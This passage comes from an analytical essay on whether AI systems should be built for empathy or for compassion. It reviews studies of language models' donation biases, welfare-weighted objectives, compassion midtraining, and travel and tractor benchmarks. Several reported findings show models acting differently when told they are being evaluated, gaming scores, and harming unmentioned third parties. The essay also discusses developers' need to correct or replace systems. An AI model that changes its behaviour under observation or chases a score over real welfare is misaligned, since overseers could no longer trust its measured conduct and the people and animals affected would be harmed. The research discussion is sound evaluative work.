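Adding up years is also only one way to be impartial. A director who gives priority to whoever is worst off might choose Amina because she will die soonest without help. With the charity's waiting list, being impartial meant following the order. These rules can lead to different choices about who should get the money, but the photograph doesn't count under any of them.

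### Replies to Bloom and Prinz

One reply is that people can direct and widen their empathy. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that empathy is partly a choice and improves with practice. Daryl Cameron, who worked on the experiments on choosing human or AI empathy, has argued that people dampen their feelings when they expect a large group's suffering to overwhelm them. In his research, people felt more sympathy for one victim than for eight only if they were skilled at regulating their emotions, although newer data count against this explanation.

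If Zaki and Cameron are right, the favoritism and the neglect of numbers are habits that people can change. But their reply does not address exhaustion, which may get worse when someone opens herself to more people's pain. They also implicitly concede a good deal to Bloom, because a person who decides to extend her empathy to distant strangers must already have some other reason to think that they matter.

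The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend what they call reflective empathy. They accept that spontaneous empathy is biased and can't take in large numbers, but point out that people can imagine someone's feelings deliberately, so they can use reflection to choose whose feelings to imagine. The charity's director could put down Amina's letter and picture one of the children the screening would save. The juror could picture the robber's years in prison.

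This answers the objections about favoritism and revenge well, but it only partly answers the one about numbers, because the director still has to multiply after picturing one of the 40 children. Persson and Savulescu also argue that imagining what others feel motivates concern for them, so a purely rational altruist might lack a reason to act. Bloom can point to the compassion training studies, in which people came to feel warmth towards sufferers without more negative feeling. That suggests concern can grow without more shared pain, though it doesn't show that concern could develop in someone who had never shared a feeling.

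Others reply that people who lack empathy are poor moral examples. This reply is aimed mainly at Prinz's claims about motivation and development. It doesn't answer Bloom's objections, since empathy can be a biased guide and still be better than none. The usual example is psychopathy, but people with psychopathy also tend to lack compassion, which Bloom wants to keep. A better test would be to study the behavior of people who care about others but rarely feel what others feel.

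### Which objections apply to machines

Schwitzgebel describes Bloom's case as mainly practical, meaning it concerns the effects of empathy rather than anything wrong with the feeling itself. An objection therefore applies to a machine only if the machine would produce the same effects.

The objection that empathy is exhausting is the easiest to set aside, since language models don't tire. It could still apply if a developer built a machine that took on people's distress.

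There is little direct evidence about revenge. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models rate a person's moral character higher simply because someone has wronged that person. They generally did, at least as much as humans do. On a nine-point scale, being a victim raised the rating by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second scenario, two of the four models with reported figures showed no increase. A model with this bias might too readily accept a user's account of the person she blames, but these ratings don't show whether it would also recommend harsher punishment for that person.

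There is more evidence for favoritism and the neglect of numbers. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran versions of the donation experiments on 16 models in March and April 2026. Raiyan gave the models a description of either a named victim or a statistical group and asked how much of $5 to donate. The average answer was $4.06 for the named victim and $3.79 for the group, a gap of 0.22 standard deviations.

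The models differed widely around that average. Kimi K2.5 favored the named victim by 1.56 standard deviations and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.00. GPT-5.2 favored the group by 0.85, and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned the same way, though not significantly. Two models gave the full $5 every time. Raiyan suspects that training models to be helpful strengthens the bias, because the gap was 1.38 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B and 0.47 for the version without that training. This was the only usable pair, since the smaller Llama either always gave the maximum or often failed to answer in the required format.

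Another experiment varied how the models reasoned before they answered.

| Instruction to the model | Named victim | Statistical group | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' experience | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Reasoning in general made the models' bias toward a named victim over a group worse, and only cost-benefit reasoning removed it. This supports Bloom's advice. Cost-benefit reasoning also worked better on the models than deliberation had on Small and colleagues' donors, because it closed the gap by raising giving to the group. But thinking about the victims' experience raised giving to the group by almost exactly as much, and raised giving to the named victim further. This gives some support to Persson and Savulescu,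 because deliberate attention to feelings made the models more generous to strangers, even though it left a gap.

Telling the models about the identifiable-victim effect backfired. They gave as much as before to the named victim and about 18 cents less to the group. Raiyan presents this as a close replication of the human result, but people in the original study gave less to the named victim instead.

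The models also did not give more when more people needed help. They gave $3.29 for one person and $2.38 for three million. With full descriptions, they gave practically the same amount to one victim and a group of eight, $3.60 and $3.59. Raiyan argues that a rational donor would give more as the number rises, but that depends on what the money buys. Five dollars might buy the same meal whether one person is hungry or three million are. The drop in giving is harder to defend, because the meal is worth no less when more people are hungry.

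The models gave slightly more to nearer victims. Named victims in places such as the United States received $4.08, compared with $3.80 for those in places such as sub-Saharan Africa. Much of the difference came from one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to near victims and $2.76 to distant ones. For statistical groups, distance made a difference of only eight cents.

The donations were imaginary, and the models' training data probably included Rokia's story. When asked directly, the models could explain the identifiable-victim effect about 94% of the time, so some may have recognised the experiment and given the answer they took to be correct. The results are therefore an uncertain guide to how a model would divide a real budget.

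These findings still raise a difficulty for anyone who hopes to avoid bias by leaving out affective empathy. Bloom blames the favoritism on shared feeling, but there is no good evidence that these models share feelings. Raiyan found that the models donated more when they rated their own distress as higher, but those ratings are also text the models generated. The models could have picked up the favoritism from charity appeals and news stories, which people write to move readers. If so, a machine could show this favoritism without having empathy.

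AI systems may also show favoritism. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models that had been confused about their identity strongly associated their own names with good words once researchers told them which model they were. Word associations are very different from decisions about who gets help, but the preference could matter if a model has to judge between itself and a rival.

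For a chatbot, the most important kind of favoritism may be towards the user. The chatbot reads her account and responds to her feelings, but it has only her description of everyone else, much as participants heard from Sheri Summers but from none of the children ahead of her. Suppose the bereaved woman asks for help with an email telling her manager that a colleague promised to finish the slides and let her down. If he made no such promise, a warm and skilful email would help her by blaming him unfairly. Even a compassionate chatbot would write it if its compassion extended only to her. Training on users' ratings could make this worse, because the colleague doesn't rate the reply.

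Some partiality towards users is reasonable. People expect a lawyer or a therapist to be on their side, and a chatbot that kept arguing the colleague's case would be of little use to a grieving woman. The chatbot can focus on her problem without deceiving or harming other people for her. Researchers could check whether a model stays within that limit by describing the same dispute to it twice, once from each person's side and in equally unhappy words. If it sides with the writer both times, its sympathy is distorting its judgement. They could then increase the number of absent people who stand to lose and see whether the model's advice changes.

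## Compassion as the design target

Building compassion into an AI system would mean making it give positive weight to the welfare of everyone its choices affect. A chatbot that blames an absent colleague to please a bereaved woman gives too little weight to his welfare, and if it keeps her typing past midnight, it neglects hers too. The weight would also have to keep governing the system's choices after further training, when nobody was checking, and when an operator's goals conflicted with it. Compassion in this sense doesn't require a warm tone, and a model trained to sound caring may lack it.

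### How large the weight must be

Suppose a lonely woman is talking to a chatbot late at night. Another hour of conversation adds 1 to the system's own objective. The hour adds 2 to her welfare because she enjoys it, but she loses 1 on each of the next five days because she is tired and doesn't ring her friends, so her welfare falls by 3 overall. If the system gives her welfare a weight of w, and ending the conversation scores 0 for both of them, continuing scores 1 − 3w. The system therefore stops when w exceeds 1/3.

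That threshold assumes the system correctly estimates her loss from the hour. If it wrongly estimates her loss as 1, continuing scores 1 − w, so the system stops only when w exceeds 1.

| What the system takes into account | Estimated effect on her | Weight needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Her enjoyment and all five bad days | −3 | More than 1/3 |
| Her enjoyment and three bad days | −1 | More than 1 |
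| Her enjoyment and two bad days | 0 | No weight is enough |
| Her enjoyment only | +2 | No weight is enough |

In the last row, a larger w makes the system more likely to continue. Compassion therefore depends on cognitive empathy that goes beyond reading her mood, because her mood is good during the conversation. The system has to estimate how she will be on Thursday, which she may never mention.

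### What the proposals would optimise

In *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, Graves and Compson (2024) propose aligning AI with the value of compassion. They argue that this would make relieving suffering an explicit goal, rather than something a system pursues through proxies such as efficiency. They define suffering as an unpleasant or anguishing experience of losing, or being threatened with losing, part of oneself, which covers grief as well as physical pain. They would begin with dementia care and palliative care, where the work strains carers' compassion and a lack of it can do irreversible harm.

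The paper is conceptual and contains no objective function or experiment. It suggests measures of success such as patients' trust, recovery and adherence to treatment. These are better than ratings of a reply's tone because they measure what happens to the patient. But they are also proxies for the patient's wellbeing, since a patient can follow a treatment fully and still be miserable.

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, does write down an objective. In this proposal, kindness is the motivation to maximise the rewards of everyone the system knows about:

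maximise Σⱼ E[ Σₖ γ^(k−t) × Rⱼ(k) ]

Rⱼ(k) is person j's reward at time k, E is the expected value, and t is the present. The outer sum runs over people and the inner sum over time from t onward. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Other people's good would be the whole objective, whereas it was only one part of the earlier formula.

To train a chatbot on this objective, Hewson would have it write a reply and then switch the names in the conversation, so that it reads the exchange from the user's side. It would use theory of mind to predict the user's response and the reward she would get. Kindness would give it a reason to adjust its own behavior using that predicted reward.

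Hewson acknowledges that nobody has tested the method, that it needs a new model architecture, and that the paper doesn't work out how to infer other people's reward functions. Inferring them is a large part of the problem. The method assumes that other people's rewards resemble the model's own, so a model trained to value long conversations might conclude that the lonely woman values them too. For simplicity, the paper also counts only rewards within the conversation, which would include the 2 she gains tonight but leave out the 5 she loses afterwards.

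Extending the calculation to the rest of her week might not be enough, because the result also depends on the discount factor. If each day counts half as much as the day before, her five bad days add up to just under 1, and the extra hour still appears to do her good.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the simpler proposal at a conference in August 2025 that companies give AI models "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thinks trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He bases his proposal on the only example he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother (Fortune, 2025).

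Hinton's proposal describes a relationship, not a training objective, so it can't be tested yet. The comparison captures why the weight has to be stable, since a mother gets up at 3 a.m. for a baby who can't pay her or replace her. It is less reassuring about control, because the baby influences when she gets up, but she decides what it eats and when it sleeps. Adults would not want that arrangement with a machine. Developers also need to be able to correct or replace a system, and few mothers would give a baby that power over them.

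### Training on documents about compassion

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a nonprofit, wants models that do more than express compassion, and it has tested a way to train them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 3,000 synthetic documents written in the style of institutional reports. They chose compassion for animals partly because developers usually give it little attention in training, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

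The documents describe institutions that consider animal welfare and get better results, but never tell anyone to care about animals. They also claim that an AI system trained to help people, tell the truth and avoid harm comes to empathise with other creatures too. Training directly optimises only the model's prediction of the next word in these texts, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh hope the model will come to treat compassion as part of what an AI assistant is like. In a separate comparison, documents that linked compassion to AI raised compassion scores more than documents about animal welfare alone.

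For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. Both copies then answered the 26 questions in ANIMA, a test about situations involving animals, and another language model graded the answers. The researchers repeated the test after giving both copies ordinary training unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
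|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large advantage over the answers disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a stable weight, because a commercial developer would normally follow the documents with far more training than that. The comparison was also uneven, since the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers.

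The last column raises doubts about the test itself. Unrelated training seems unlikely to have made that model more compassionate, yet it raised the score by 11 points. The score probably depends partly on how well a model answers questions in general. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that nobody has yet compared the automatic grader with human experts. Because ANIMA grades written answers, a high score shows that a model expresses and reasons about compassion, but not that it would give anything up for an animal.

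One result suggests that the documents taught models something broader than opinions about animals. Although the documents never mentioned humans, models trained on them scored higher on a 15-question test of compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after further training. The researchers found no significant change in general ability or in results on the safety tests they ran.

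However, the documents present compassion as a route to efficiency and innovation, so a model might learn from them to be compassionate only when it brings those benefits. The lonely woman needs a system that will stop even if it loses something by doing so.

Developers also publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Such a document can state the aim of serving users' long-term interests, but the model gives those interests weight in its choices only if training makes it do so. The developer also has to decide who judges what those interests are, and what the model should do if an operator would rather keep the user talking.

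### Whether concern needs shared feeling

Graves and Compson use a psychological account of compassion with five elements: recognising suffering, understanding that all people suffer, feeling for the person, tolerating the discomfort this causes, and being motivated to help. The feeling and the discomfort are the difficult elements for a machine, and Graves and Compson describe two ways to deal with them. One is to follow Christov-Moore and colleagues and build at least a substitute for suffering into the machine. The other is to treat motivation as more basic than feeling.

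The second approach relies on the fact that people appraise events by the goals they already have. A father is frightened when his son runs towards a road because he already wants the boy to be safe. His fear comes from his concern, so it can't have created the concern. If that is right, a machine might have the concern without the fear.

Those who think compassion needs an emotional part can argue that an agent that cares only about itself has no reason to make a sacrifice for anyone else unless it expects a reward or a punishment. A very powerful AI system might have little reason to fear punishment. On this view, sharing people's suffering would give the system its own reason to relieve it. Reasoning could then correct the bias toward whoever happened to be in front of it by extending its concern to other people.

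This argument assumes that the agent begins by caring only about itself, but a developer doesn't have to start with such an agent. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents shared food because the objective the researchers gave them included another agent's welfare. Shared feeling may be how people usually come to care about others, but it may not be the only way an agent could.

The emotional view is stronger on stability. A person can't easily stop being upset by a child's scream, whereas the effect of CaML's documents faded with modest further training. But a machine's shared distress would also come from its design and training, and nobody has shown that it would last longer. Researchers could train one system to have an internal state coupled to people's distress and another to put a direct weight on their welfare, then give both the same unrelated training and see which still made sacrifices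 for people. Until someone finds a difference, shared feeling looks like an optional and risky way to get a weight on welfare that developers might be able to build directly.

### Paternalism and mistaken ideas of welfare

Paternalism is overriding a person's choice for her own good. Suppose the late conversation is good for the lonely woman because it is the anniversary of a death and she has taken tomorrow off. The hour is worth 2 to her, but the system still estimates its value to her at −3. Any w above 1/3 makes the system end a conversation that both of them would be better off continuing. Raising w would protect her from a system that underestimates her losses, but it does not correct this mistake.

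A compassionate system has a good reason to ask her instead. Suppose w is 1 and the system thinks the hour is equally likely to leave her 3 worse off or 2 better off. Continuing without asking scores −2 or 3, an average of 0.5, and stopping scores 0. If it asks and she answers accurately, it can stop in the bad case and continue in the good one, which scores 1.5 on average. A system with w = 0 gains nothing by asking, because it will keep her talking whatever she says.

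Her answer may not be accurate, since at midnight people often underestimate how tired they will be. But the system could ask earlier in the evening what time she wants to stop, and remind her then. It could also say why it is concerned and leave the decision to her. A doctor can care a great deal about a patient who smokes without taking away his cigarettes. Giving her welfare a high weight doesn't entitle the system to promote it by every means, and her freedom to decide is also part of her welfare.

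Hewson's proposal would need such limits. The paper notes that a kind model would follow its instructions less closely, so it would need new safeguards. That independence would help the lonely woman if an operator told the system to keep her online, but not if the system ignored a reasonable instruction from her because it predicted that following it would harm her.

Accurately predicting how someone will feel doesn't settle what is good for her. Graves and Compson discuss Robert Sparrow's argument that older people who choose robot carers, and feel happier with them than with human ones, would still be worse off because they would lack respect and valued relationships. The paper also cites research in which some older people in Japan preferred robot care because they didn't feel obliged to give something in return. A system that maximised reported happiness would give these people robots,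 while one that followed Sparrow might insist on human company they didn't want.

Graves and Compson answer that systems should allow for differences in patients' values. They draw on work that warns of a new paternalism "practiced not by doctors, but by algorithm" and recommends that systems ask each patient explicitly about her values. Asking works well when a patient knows what she wants and can say so. It is harder in dementia care, one of the first uses they propose, because a patient's present wishes may conflict with those she had before her illness.

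### People and animals outside the conversation

A system can be devoted to its user and still harm other people. Graves and Compson think a system that understood the universality of suffering would not relieve one person's suffering by greatly increasing other people's. Hewson's objective also includes third parties, but only those the system knows about and whose rewards it can estimate. The chatbot knows about the colleague in the bereaved woman's email only through the woman's complaint.

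*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models consider third parties that nobody mentions. Ten models acted as travel agents with search and booking tools. In one scenario, the user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the seven options include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show. The benchmark has 13 such scenarios, with variations in price, rating and order.

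Booking at random would avoid the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so between 19% and 40% of the time. When the system prompt described a travel company that favors experiences good for people, animals and places, the rates rose by an average of 48 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%.

The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the user's request, so the low scores also reflect how hard the models tried to give users what they asked for, and don't show that the models gave animals no weight. The models also had to book without asking follow-up questions, whereas a considerate human agent might have asked whether the customer wanted to see a bullfight.

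On average, the models avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid activities whose effects on animals had attracted more public attention. With 13 scenarios, this correlation is only suggestive, but it is more consistent with the models having learned which activities people criticise than with them estimating how much each animal suffers.

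Concern for third parties can also conflict with respect for the user. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that almost all models struggled when compassion for animals conflicted with cultural or religious sensitivities, and that many prioritized the sensitivities. Faunalytics regards this as a serious failing. Others could see it as reasonable restraint, at least where the practice is legal and the user has asked for help rather than moral advice. Deciding that a model should give some weight to animals' welfare doesn't settle how much weight it should give to that welfare relative to the user's wishes.

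### Choices that cost the system something

Concern that exists only in a model's words is the hardest failure to detect from those words, so its actions are better evidence. In a study that Graves and Compson cite, patients asked what made them feel that a physician cared mentioned listening most often, then following up and running tests. They mentioned body language and empathy less often.

Researchers could turn the lonely woman's case into a direct test. They could tell a model that it will be scored on minutes of conversation, give it good evidence that the user needs to sleep, and record whether it encourages her to end the conversation. By varying how many points it would lose, they could find how large a loss makes it stop encouraging her. The same method works for approval if the model loses points whenever the user dislikes an honest answer. The study of companion apps' replies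 to goodbyes came close to this test, but it couldn't measure how much a longer conversation was worth to the systems.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will give up fuel to spare animals. Models drive tractors in a simulated farm and try to bring in as much corn as possible. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually uses two units of fuel. Rocks and hay bales serve as controls. Driving over a rock damages the tractor, so a model that avoids rocks has understood the game. Hay bales can be crushed without penalty, so a model that avoids them too may just be cautious.

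One version of the instructions listed harvest, teamwork and morality as the criteria for scoring the crew, without defining morality. The other left morality out. The table shows how often eight of the nine models drove over what was in front of them.

| Model | Animals, morality scored | Hay bales, morality scored | Animals, morality left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
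| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

When the instructions mentioned morality, most of these models accepted a loss to spare animals but not to spare hay, so they were responding to something about animals. The models may have been partly protecting the farmer's property, since all nine killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs.

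Without the moral criterion, three of the models drove over every animal they met. About a fifth of detours used no extra fuel, so an agent with any positive w would have taken them. DeepSeek considered that it might be supposed to avoid the animals, then noted that "the briefing doesn't mention any penalty". In terms of the earlier model, this looks like the behavior of an agent whose own score had included morality, rather than one that gave weight to the animals themselves. However, a pig in this game is only a word in a prompt. The models had instructions to treat the shift as real, but a model could reasonably give a simulated pig no weight and still care about a real one.

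With morality scored, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving used one unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used eight. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when swerving used the most fuel. But no tractor ever ran out of fuel, so even these models gave up little. Terra also harvested the most corn, which suggests that the models rarely had to choose between the animals and the corn.

Telling a model what the researchers were measuring changed the results more. Sonnet 5 ran over 19% of the animals in the ordinary version, 10% when told it was being evaluated, and 0.6% when told that the treatment of animals would count towards the score. A test of concern for users would therefore also need to hide its purpose, or it would measure how well a model pursues a score.

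The travel and farm benchmarks also rank models differently. Of the four models that took both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the farm test. The travel test requires a model to notice a harm that nobody has pointed out, while the farm test shows it the animal and the price. In the farm test, models can also take corn from a neighbor's field, a harm that nobody points out, and the moral criterion did not significantly change how much they took. Giving weight to others' welfare has no effect on harms that the system never considers.

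The moral instruction was also easy to weaken. With reasoning switched off, Haiku 4.5 hit 94.3% of the animals instead of 4.5%, even though morality still counted towards the score. Adding four bullet points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the operating instructions made the models answer as machine operators rather than as moral agents. A commercial chatbot's system prompt also consists largely of operating instructions, so they could weaken a single line about caring for users in the same way.
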